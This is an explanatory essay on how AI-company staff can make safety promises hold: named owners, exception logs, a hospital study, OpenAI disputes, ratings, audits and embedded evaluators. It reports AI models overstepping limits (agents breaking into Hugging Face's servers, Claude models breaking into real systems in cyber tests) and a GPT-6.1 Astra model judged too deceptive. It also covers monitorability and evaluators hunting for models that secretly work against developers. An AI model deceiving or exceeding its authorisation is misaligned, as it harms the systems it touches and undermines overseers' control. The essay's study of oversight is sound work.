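The owner should be one person, with a deputy, who is senior enough to hold up a launch and isn't responsible for the launch date. Committees did so well in the diversity study that it makes sense to add a small one with members from product, security, sales and legal. A junior owner will send reminders that nobody answers, while a very senior one may have too many other duties and leave this one to an assistant. The paperwork may also fall on the company's best safety researchers and leave them less time for research, which Karnofsky worries about too.

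Next, the owner should write down which decisions need approval. The list should cover more than new model releases, because the promise can also fail when the company puts an existing model into a new product, lets customers retrain it, adjusts a classifier, exempts a customer or signs a contract with a partner. Anthropic's officer had to review the safeguards before several of these. Approval should be a required step in the company's release system, so that nobody has to remember it. Teams may try to avoid it by calling a release a preview or an update. If the list is too long, though, the owner will have too many requests to read each one before approving it.

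For each kind of decision, the company should set out what evidence the owner must receive, about which version of the model, and how many days before launch. If the evidence is late, the company should delay the launch. This fails if the marketing department has already announced the date, because everyone will then treat the evidence as a formality. It can also fail less visibly, when testers know that a bad result would be very expensive for the company and start interpreting unclear results in the model's favor.

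Some exceptions will be reasonable, so the rules should state who can grant them. The person who requests an exception should never be the one who approves it, and every exception should have an end date. Anthropic's policy allowed the chief executive and the officer to approve temporary substitutes for ASL-3 safeguards that gave the same level of assurance, but they had to share their plan with the board and the trust. Without a rule like this, the chief executive may grant an exception informally, and the owner may find out after the launch.

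The log should include every exception, refusal and missed deadline, even the minor ones. AI Productivity reported that Anthropic had admitted to running some tests three days late in the policy's first year. A delay like that may be harmless, but a log would show whether it was becoming a habit. The entries below are invented:

| Date | Exception | Requested by | Approved by | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
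| 3 March | Vaccine laboratory can use the model without the biology classifier | Sales | Owner | 3 June |
| 18 March | Partner platform can launch before its monitoring is ready | Partnerships | Chief executive, against the owner's advice | 1 April |
| 1 April | Same platform, two more weeks | Partnerships | Chief executive | 15 April |
| 15 April | Same platform, two more weeks | Partnerships | No name recorded | 29 April |

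None of these entries looks alarming alone, but together they show that a two-week exception has lasted six weeks and that by the end nobody was willing to put their name to it. A log is useless if people record only the requests that went smoothly, and they will probably do that if the owner uses the log to assign blame.

Finally, the owner should take the log to the board every quarter and tell the board about any serious disagreement before the launch. Anthropic's policy required executives to share their decision with the board before going ahead, but not to wait for the board's approval. Directors may also lack the technical knowledge to ask good questions, or an executive may remove the objections from the summary they receive. The owner should therefore give them the full log and meet them at least once a year without the chief executive present.

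## Invoking the promise when colleagues resist

Even with a named owner and a clear procedure, a promise can fail when some people refuse to change their routine and the people it would help are afraid to insist on it. Kellogg (2009), in *Operating Room*, observed this problem at two American teaching hospitals that faced the same new limit on surgeons' working hours. The directors of both wanted to comply, but only one hospital changed how its surgeons worked.

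### The same rule in two hospitals

Doctors training in surgery traditionally worked 100 to 120 hours a week. In July 2003 the organization that accredits their training programmes limited them to 80. A hospital that broke the limit risked its accreditation, yet over the following year only a third of general surgery programmes kept their first-year trainees within it.

Kellogg spent 15 months observing two hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore, as they prepared for the limit. The hospitals had similar numbers of surgeons and residents and organized the work in the same way. In July 2002 both created a night team so that interns could work from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. instead of 4 a.m. to 9 p.m. To leave on time, an intern had to hand over unfinished routine work, such as the paperwork for a new patient, to a more senior resident. This broke an old convention that junior surgeons didn't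 ask their seniors to do chores.

Many surgeons and senior residents resisted at both hospitals. They argued that patients were safer when one doctor followed them throughout, and that interns learned surgery by being there. Seniors also disliked doing work they thought they had left behind. They gossiped about interns who tried to hand over tasks, and several surgeons admitted to spending less time teaching those interns. Kellogg told MIT News that many trainees didn't want shorter hours either, although they often fell asleep while she was observing them.

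In private interviews before the change, Kellogg also found supporters among the senior and chief residents, 12 at Advent and 11 at Bayshore. They encouraged each other over lunch and eventually persuaded the heads of surgery to restate the rule. Interns began handing over work again, but opponents on the night team pretended to forget some of it. At Advent, surgeons had to cancel an operation because nobody had finished the preparation, and a chief resident blamed the intern.

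The supporters at Bayshore then gave up, but those at Advent persisted. Ten and a half months after the night team started, the surgeons at Advent agreed to give an intern the night shifts that the most reluctant seniors had been covering. Kellogg had seen no handovers of routine work at either hospital before the change. Afterwards, interns at Advent handed over routine work in 91% of the 35 shift changes she tracked, while interns at Bayshore did so in none of 30.

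### A meeting without the opponents

Kellogg traces the difference to a daily meeting. Each team at Advent met in the late afternoon to review its patients, usually in a conference room or a quiet part of the ward. Residents moved between teams every few weeks, so in some months a team happened to contain only supporters. Its meeting then included everyone whose job had to change: the chief resident, the daytime senior, the intern and the night resident. Bayshore's teams met in a lounge where other residents were using the computers, and usually only two members came.

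The Advent teams used these meetings to solve practical problems. An intern who no longer arrived at 4 a.m. had no time to write notes on patients before surgery. The night resident offered to write them, and the chief agreed that after a busy night they could wait until later in the day. A night resident at Bayshore made an intern the same offer, but one night she was too busy to write the notes. Nobody had agreed what to do in that case, so the intern tried to write them during a conference and blamed himself.

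Kellogg recorded 31 of the supporters' afternoon meetings at Advent. In 61% of them the team identified a problem of this kind together, and in 55% it worked out a solution. She saw neither in the supporters' lunchtime conversations at either hospital. These conversations helped people feel less alone but never brought a whole team together.

The meetings also changed how interns felt about the rule. "I'm just sticking by the rules," one said, explaining that handing over work no longer felt like asking for a favour. The rule had existed all year, but this intern could rely on it only after working with several helpful chiefs and night residents. When surgeons complained about forgotten tasks, supporters could also point to colleagues on the successful teams who handed over work without trouble.

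Two hospitals are a small sample to generalize from, and Kellogg acknowledges that Advent's supporters may have been more skilful. Advent was also the more prestigious hospital. But its supporters didn't try out the new arrangements in meetings where an opponent was present, so an open-minded culture is not a good explanation for the difference. Both hospitals had sympathetic directors and an accreditor that could punish them, so the study can't show whether the meetings would have worked without either. It also measured whether interns handed over work, not whether patients did better.

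The hospital interns could try the new arrangement every evening and improve it, but a safety researcher may have one chance to influence a few executives' decision about an AI launch. Kellogg's findings probably apply best to repeated work, such as getting each model to the testers on time. That work also needs several people to cooperate, including the engineer who prepares the release version and the manager who allocates computing power.

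Nobody has observed an AI company as closely as Kellogg observed these hospitals. OpenAI has had the most public disputes, but the accounts come from former employees, anonymous sources and the company itself, and they contain little about what people said in meetings.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

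Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received the computing power it was promised. About six people familiar with the team said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to OODA Loop, a team member said the company often refused even a fraction of the promised amount. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

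The promise looked exact, but people disagreed about whether it meant a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or a fifth of what it had later. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 400 two years later, the first reading would give the team 20 units, or 5% of the new total, and the second would give it 80. OpenAI also hadn't said how much the team would get in each of the four years, so a manager who refused a request could say that the chips would come later.

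The team could not stop a launch or take the chips it needed. Leike wrote in his posts that he had disagreed with leadership about priorities "for quite some time", and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He didn't mention the 20% there, and it isn't clear whether the team quoted the figure when it asked for chips. Still, a public number and two very senior leaders weren't enough to get the team the resources. Outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI divided its chips, so the company faced little embarrassment until people left.

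OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the missing computing power. Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied publicly to Leike's posts, saying that he was right and the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024 Altman described the 20% as a commitment to safety efforts "across the entire company", though people close to OpenAI had understood it as a promise to one team. The new description could cover safety work that product teams would have done anyway.

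OpenAI also dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike ended his posts by telling the remaining employees, "I am counting on you." Many of them left too, and that August Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had gone, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike's resignation drew attention to the broken promise, but it also removed one of the people best placed to keep asking OpenAI for the chips.

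### A party before the tests

OpenAI's 2023 pledge to the White House included testing models before release. The following spring, the company gave its testers about a week to check GPT-4o for catastrophic risks under a new procedure. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that leadership had set a May launch date and invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three people familiar with the testing said some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

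A spokesperson replied that OpenAI hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the company's preparedness team told the newspaper that the testers had finished their work, but that this hadn't been the best way to do it. GPT-4o came out on 13 May as planned.

The pledge gave the testers little leverage, because it didn't specify how long testing should take. A manager could have argued that it didn't cover GPT-4o, which was faster and cheaper than its predecessor but no better at many written tasks. The *Post*'s sources spoke to a reporter after the launch, too late to affect the date, and outsiders don't know whether any of them had quoted the pledge to a manager. It's also unclear whether the pledge caused the testing, since OpenAI's own safety framework called for it too.

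The party was a minor detail, but it made a bad test result more awkward to report. A tester who found a serious danger that week would have had to ask executives to cancel an event they had just invited everyone to.

### A model that OpenAI held back

The testers had more success in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers.

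OpenAI's leadership still made the decision, but this time the researchers could offer a simple comparison. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorized and one of whether it reported what it had done. The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study often had no target score to give engineers, but any product team can understand that a new model should do no worse than the last one.

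It's hard to credit a published promise for this. Jain attributed the decision to the test results and the company's own standard. A model that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, so this may have been an example of the quality argument that Ahlawat and colleagues found so effective. OpenAI already had an earlier Astra model, which probably made it easier to wait.

OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Two months before, its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman had publicly supported a slower pace of development earlier in September, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Any of these could have made a delay more attractive, and they may have given the researchers' objections more weight, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

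OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributed slower releases to the company's stricter requirements.

### Three dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". All three worked on making AI systems safe to monitor and control. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

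OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

The researchers gave their own account in an open letter. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the explanation is different for each person:

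| Researcher | Activity in question | The researcher's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communicating with METR about the break-in | This was part of the job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation |
| Balesni | Working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable | Senior people supported the work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
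| Wang | Opening a sensitive email in an executive's account | Wang had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

They also denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote on social media that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The main factual dispute is whether the rules were clear. If OpenAI had told Korbak exactly what could be shared with METR, it could reasonably object to an employee ignoring those limits, even with good motives. If the company was making up the rules as it went along, it may have punished someone for guessing wrong. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. Wang's case may have been unrelated to any safety promise.

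The letter relies on two promises, as in the "rightful resistance" that Simmons describes. Altman had said on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access, and the researchers asked the company to follow through. They also asked it to keep its models monitorable, quoting OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who had said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race towards designs that people can't monitor.

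But the researchers wrote the letter after losing their jobs. The letter isn't evidence that OpenAI fired them for invoking a promise, or that a promise would have protected them. METR's report on the break-in came out in late August, so much of Korbak's work with METR must have come before Altman's pledge. The researchers had no power to stop a launch or reverse their dismissal, and OpenAI defended its decision.

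The company did sign agreements with four outside assessors in November, but researchers told NPR that the arrangement fell far short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The letter had also asked for clear rules on how employees could work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI's published protocols for the assessors include a section on discussions with employees, but the assessors would have needed such rules even without the letter.

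The researchers most feared the effect on colleagues. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outsiders nothing. That would weaken any promise that depends on outsiders finding out about a breach, even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals.

### Taking the argument outside

When internal objections fail, some employees appeal to the public or to governments. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024, had 13 signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

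The signatories asked AI companies for four new promises. Companies would stop using contracts that bar criticism of risks, create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization, and support open criticism as long as employees protected trade secrets. Companies would also not retaliate against someone who revealed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough, because it mostly covered illegal acts and many dangerous uses of AI were still legal.

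The first request was a response to OpenAI asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it and threatening to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been prepared to lose about $1.7 million. After press reports in May, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and would release former employees from the agreements.

That concession came before the letter, so the letter could not have caused it. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's new safety committee. California later gave some safety staff legal protection, but the letter was only one of many arguments for doing so.

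By July 2026 far more people were willing to sign. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They weren't asking one employer to stop alone, so they avoided the objection that a competitor would launch first.

An employer can fire three people much more easily than 394. But a large group has to agree on a text, which tends to make the request general. The signatories could not halt any project, and their request did not give testers more time with the next model.

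Three weeks later OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, whose title used the letter's key word. According to Korbak and colleagues, Wang had coined this use of the term. But the company gave the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's growing cybersecurity abilities as the reasons for its new measures. The employees may have influenced the company's language without changing what it did, or the letter may have made executives more confident that their staff would accept a slower schedule.

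Going outside the company also carries risks that the signatories can't control. The July letter was meant to make coordination easier, but it became evidence in the subscribers' antitrust suit.

### Choosing how and when to object

A safety advocate who expects resistance usually has to decide when to object before deciding how. The best time is while the launch date is still open. Suppose a company has promised its testers 15 working days with each release version. The same request becomes more expensive as the launch approaches:

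| When the advocate raises it | What has to change |
|---|---|
| 40 working days before launch | The engineers plan an earlier handover |
| 15 working days before launch | The testers must start today, and any serious problem will probably delay the launch |
| 5 working days before launch | The company delays the launch by two weeks or breaks its promise |
| After launch | The company can only restrict or withdraw the model |

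In 2024, OpenAI set a launch date first, and the testing had to fit around it. An advocate who knows the promise well can ask for the testing period when the project manager draws up the schedule, before anyone has told customers the date or planned a launch party. Advent's supporters needed almost a year to change a routine, so the last week before a launch is too late to start looking for allies.

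Raising a concern privately is often the right first step. The manager may not know about the promise, or may be willing to fix the problem if nobody is watching. But a private conversation leaves no evidence, and the manager can forget it as conveniently as the night residents at Advent forgot their tasks. If the conversation doesn't produce a definite change within a day or two, the advocate should put the question in writing. This invented message would be enough:

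> Our published framework gives the testing team 15 working days with the release version. We received it this morning, so testing will finish on 24 June, but the launch is planned for 17 June. Can we move the launch? If you'd rather request an exception, who should approve it?

The message gives the manager two legitimate choices, the second of which requires someone to take responsibility by name. It doesn't accuse anyone or predict a catastrophe. The advocate should also send it to the promise's owner, who may be able to resolve the matter before it becomes a fight.

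Managers may still dislike having the question on record. The directors at Advent and Bayshore supported the shorter week, but both hospitals avoided collecting time sheets because the accreditor could have asked to see them. A written objection is therefore likely to get a more careful answer, but it may also make the manager more defensive. Putting the question in writing works better as a routine part of every launch than as something an advocate does only when angry.

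Speaking alone is quicker and may be enough for a small problem, but it's much riskier when the objection threatens a popular launch, because colleagues can put it down to one person's temperament. Kellogg's study suggests bringing together someone from each job that would have to change, leaving out the strongest opponents at first. For a testing dispute, that might be a tester, the engineer who prepares the model, someone from the product team and a lawyer. They can work out how to deliver the model earlier, then take that plan to the manager.

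It helps if the group already has a reason to meet. Advent's residents didn't have to explain their afternoon meetings, which were part of the job. A new private group with its own chat channel could look like a faction, and its messages could later look like a plot. A regular testing meeting is safer. The most senior supporter should raise the problem with executives, because interns took most of the punishment in the hospitals and junior researchers probably would in an AI company.

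Anyone whose job includes talking to outsiders should get written permission before sharing anything sensitive. By the researchers' account, Balesni had kept managers informed and understood that senior people supported the work, but this didn't prevent the dismissal. A message that names the organization, the documents it may see and the person who approved sharing them protects an employee much better than a general impression of support. If nobody will write that message, the employee may not have permission.

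## Bringing in ratings, certificates and outside assessors

Colleagues find it harder to dismiss a safety advocate's objection when an outside auditor, evaluator or rating body raises the same one. A public rating compares the company with its rivals, and a certificate comes with an audit date that works as a deadline. An expert evaluator can give a second opinion on a risk that managers have dismissed, and if the evaluator publishes its findings, the company can't keep a poor result quiet.

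Any of these checks can also become a formality. The best evidence on when this happens comes from studies of pollution, which researchers can measure independently of what the assessor reports.

### A poor grade

In the early 2000s KLD, a firm that rated American companies for socially minded investors, began covering many more companies. The newly rated companies hadn't chosen to be rated, so researchers could study the effect of unsolicited ratings. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel tracked the toxic emissions of several hundred companies. Those with poor environmental ratings later cut their emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was strongest in heavily regulated industries and at companies that could improve cheaply.

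Poorly rated companies had more room to improve, so some of their cuts may have happened even without the rating. Still, the pattern suggests that a bad grade is most useful to an advocate who already has an inexpensive remedy to propose.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D−. The July 2026 edition also made specific recommendations to companies, which are probably more useful inside a company than the grade. The July 2025 edition, for example, noted that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. A policy manager at a rival could take that to the legal department and ask what prevented their company from doing the same, since it would cost almost nothing and OpenAI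 had already shown that it was possible.

The index also creates work before the grades come out, because companies receive a questionnaire. In the 2025 version, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether outsiders had tested a particular model before release, who they were and which risks they had covered. In answers the institute published, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private evaluators, and said they had received early versions of its o3 model. An employee who has to fill in such a form can ask product managers months beforehand what the company will be able to write.

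Executives can dismiss a rating by calling the institute biased, because it campaigns on AI risk. They can also point to a different rater, since raters may disagree. *Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (Chatterji, Durand and colleagues, 2016) found little agreement among six raters of corporate social responsibility. And a comparison with rivals puts little pressure on a company when all the rivals do badly. In December 2025, no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than today's.

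### A certificate for the paperwork

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. A certified company must have an environmental policy, set objectives, keep records and try to improve, but the standard sets no limits on pollution. Olivier Boiral studied nine certified industrial organizations in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007). He concluded that much of what they did to meet the standard was ceremonial. People worked hard on documents to satisfy the auditor, while daily work often changed little. Managers still presented the system as rational and effective, which is why Boiral called it a "rational myth".

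Nine case studies can show how ceremonial compliance happens, but not how common it is. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, reached a more favourable conclusion after comparing more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than similar facilities without them. Certified companies may already have been keener to cut emissions, although Potoski and Prakash tried to allow for that. They also point out that, unlike ISO 14001, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme went years without outside audits.

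ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A company has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside certification body then checks the arrangements. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

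The standard doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be or how long testers should have with it. The company also chooses which products and departments the certificate covers, so it might not cover the team training the next model. An advocate should read the scope statement before citing the certificate.

Within that scope, the audit can be useful. If the auditor finds that the company hasn't followed its own procedure, the company has to correct the problem to keep the certificate, and a salesperson who has promised the certificate to customers will want it corrected quickly. The compulsory management review also gives safety staff a regular meeting at which executives must look at unfinished work. Someone who wants a 15-day testing period should therefore try to get it into the company's procedures first, so that the auditor can check for it even though the standard does not require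 it.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The clearest evidence about auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit to the state regulator every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one the next year if it disliked the result.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for some factories, as they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.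 The remaining factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for fine particles in smoke (particulates), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more honest under the new one, so the difference can't be due simply to having more honest people.

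Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. This is stronger evidence than most studies of corporate promises provide, because factories were randomly assigned to the new rules and the researchers measured the pollution themselves.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat visits. The auditors could also measure smoke and compare it with a legal limit, and the regulator could close a factory that exceeded it. Nobody can yet make a comparable measurement of the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe.

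AI companies mostly use arrangements closer to Gujarat's old system. Under the 2026 White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but it conceded when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). An employee who argues for such funding can therefore quote the company.

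### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, in which an assessor checks whether a company follows its frontier safety framework, from adequacy reviews, in which an assessor checks whether the framework is good enough. The paper concentrates on compliance reviews, which Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission.

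A compliance review suits an advocate whose company has a strong framework but often ignores it. If the framework is weak, the company can pass the review even if its tests would miss a serious danger.

Staff may benefit from the review even before it produces findings. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other industries in which employees improved their work when they expected an audit, and sometimes told auditors about problems they had kept from senior managers. They also propose giving employees a lightly redacted report under a confidentiality agreement. This would help safety staff, who often can't see whether another department has done its part.

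The proposal describes reviews of increasing ambition. The smallest and largest differ so much that a company could truthfully announce "an independent review" after doing either:

| | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with technical experts |
| Evidence | Published documents, organization charts and similar material | Also internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
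| Method | Reads the framework as written | Turns the framework into a detailed list of controls and checks each one |
| Published result | That a review took place | A summary report |
| If the company has broken its framework | Nothing has to wait | Certain decisions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would give an advocate almost nothing to quote. The row about waiting probably matters most, because a company can easily ignore a finding that arrives after the launch and delays nothing. Turning the framework into a list of controls would also help, because someone would have to define "adequate" before the reviewer arrived, and safety staff could ask to do it.

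Security teams may object to this, with some reason. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest recording which files reviewers open and limiting each reviewer to the systems they need. Reviews also take staff time, and employees may write less down if they know an outsider will read their messages.

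### Evaluators with desks in the building

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company during training or internal use. Apollo evaluates models for deceptive behaviour and would like to do more external testing, but the break-in at Hugging Face supports its argument. The break-in began well before any final version existed for outsiders to test.

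In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Within about two months both companies had given assessors access, on rather different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions.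 It can, however, require them to leave out some sensitive information.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower assignment. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

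| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Selected models, records and staff, agreed for each project |
| Scope | Broad assessments of risk | A specific assignment for each assessor |
| Payment | METR has generally refused payment for evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits | Transluce accepts none, but OpenAI covers its computing |
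| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how these affected their conclusions |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay and some subjects are off limits |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts that this is "not comparable" to an employee's access. However, it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI at least some reason not to refuse.

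Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seriously limits what the public can learn, since those models may be the most capable. But the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the committee. If an executive doesn't pass on a safety researcher's warning, the directors may still receive the same warning from Transluce.

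Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential. One of those conditions directly affects employees who want to raise a concern. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

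This rule is reasonable, because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. But it also means that an employee who tells Apollo about a rushed test may see nothing about it in the published report. Telling Apollo which records show the test dates would be more useful, provided the employee has permission to discuss them.

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is closer to technical help than to an inspection. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work may well make models safer, but an advocate shouldn't present it to the board as an independent audit.

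Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but points out that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. A company that has made two promises about the same thing can meet the weaker one and announce success, so safety staff should keep a copy of the stronger one.

Preparing for an outside assessment can reveal problems before the assessor starts work. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and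 found no others as serious. Anthropic might not have discovered the fourth incident if it hadn't had to prepare material for METR.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviews show that a second opinion can be useful but can still leave much unsettled.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed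 with the conclusion, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The verdict did not affect whether Anthropic could use the model, but an employee who had wanted a better survey could now cite a respected outsider's list of faults and ask to work on them. That may be the most practical benefit of a second opinion.

In October METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's argument, the August risk report's section on misalignment (when a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk of catastrophic harm had probably been low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Anthropic's models are quickly becoming more capable,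 so the main reason for thinking the risk is low may not hold for long.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR could therefore agree that the risk was low, but it couldn't establish that the models had no hidden aims, or that Anthropic would notice if a later model did.

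The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, without the access that the embedded team later received, so they had to rely on the company's description of its own monitoring. But the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small wording changes after hearing from the company and kept its conclusions.

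METR had far more access for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed their early warning threshold.

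The public and private versions of the August risk report also differed on the acceleration factor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the acceleration as "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Any policy employee who had argued for the franker wording would have welcomed METR's suggestion.

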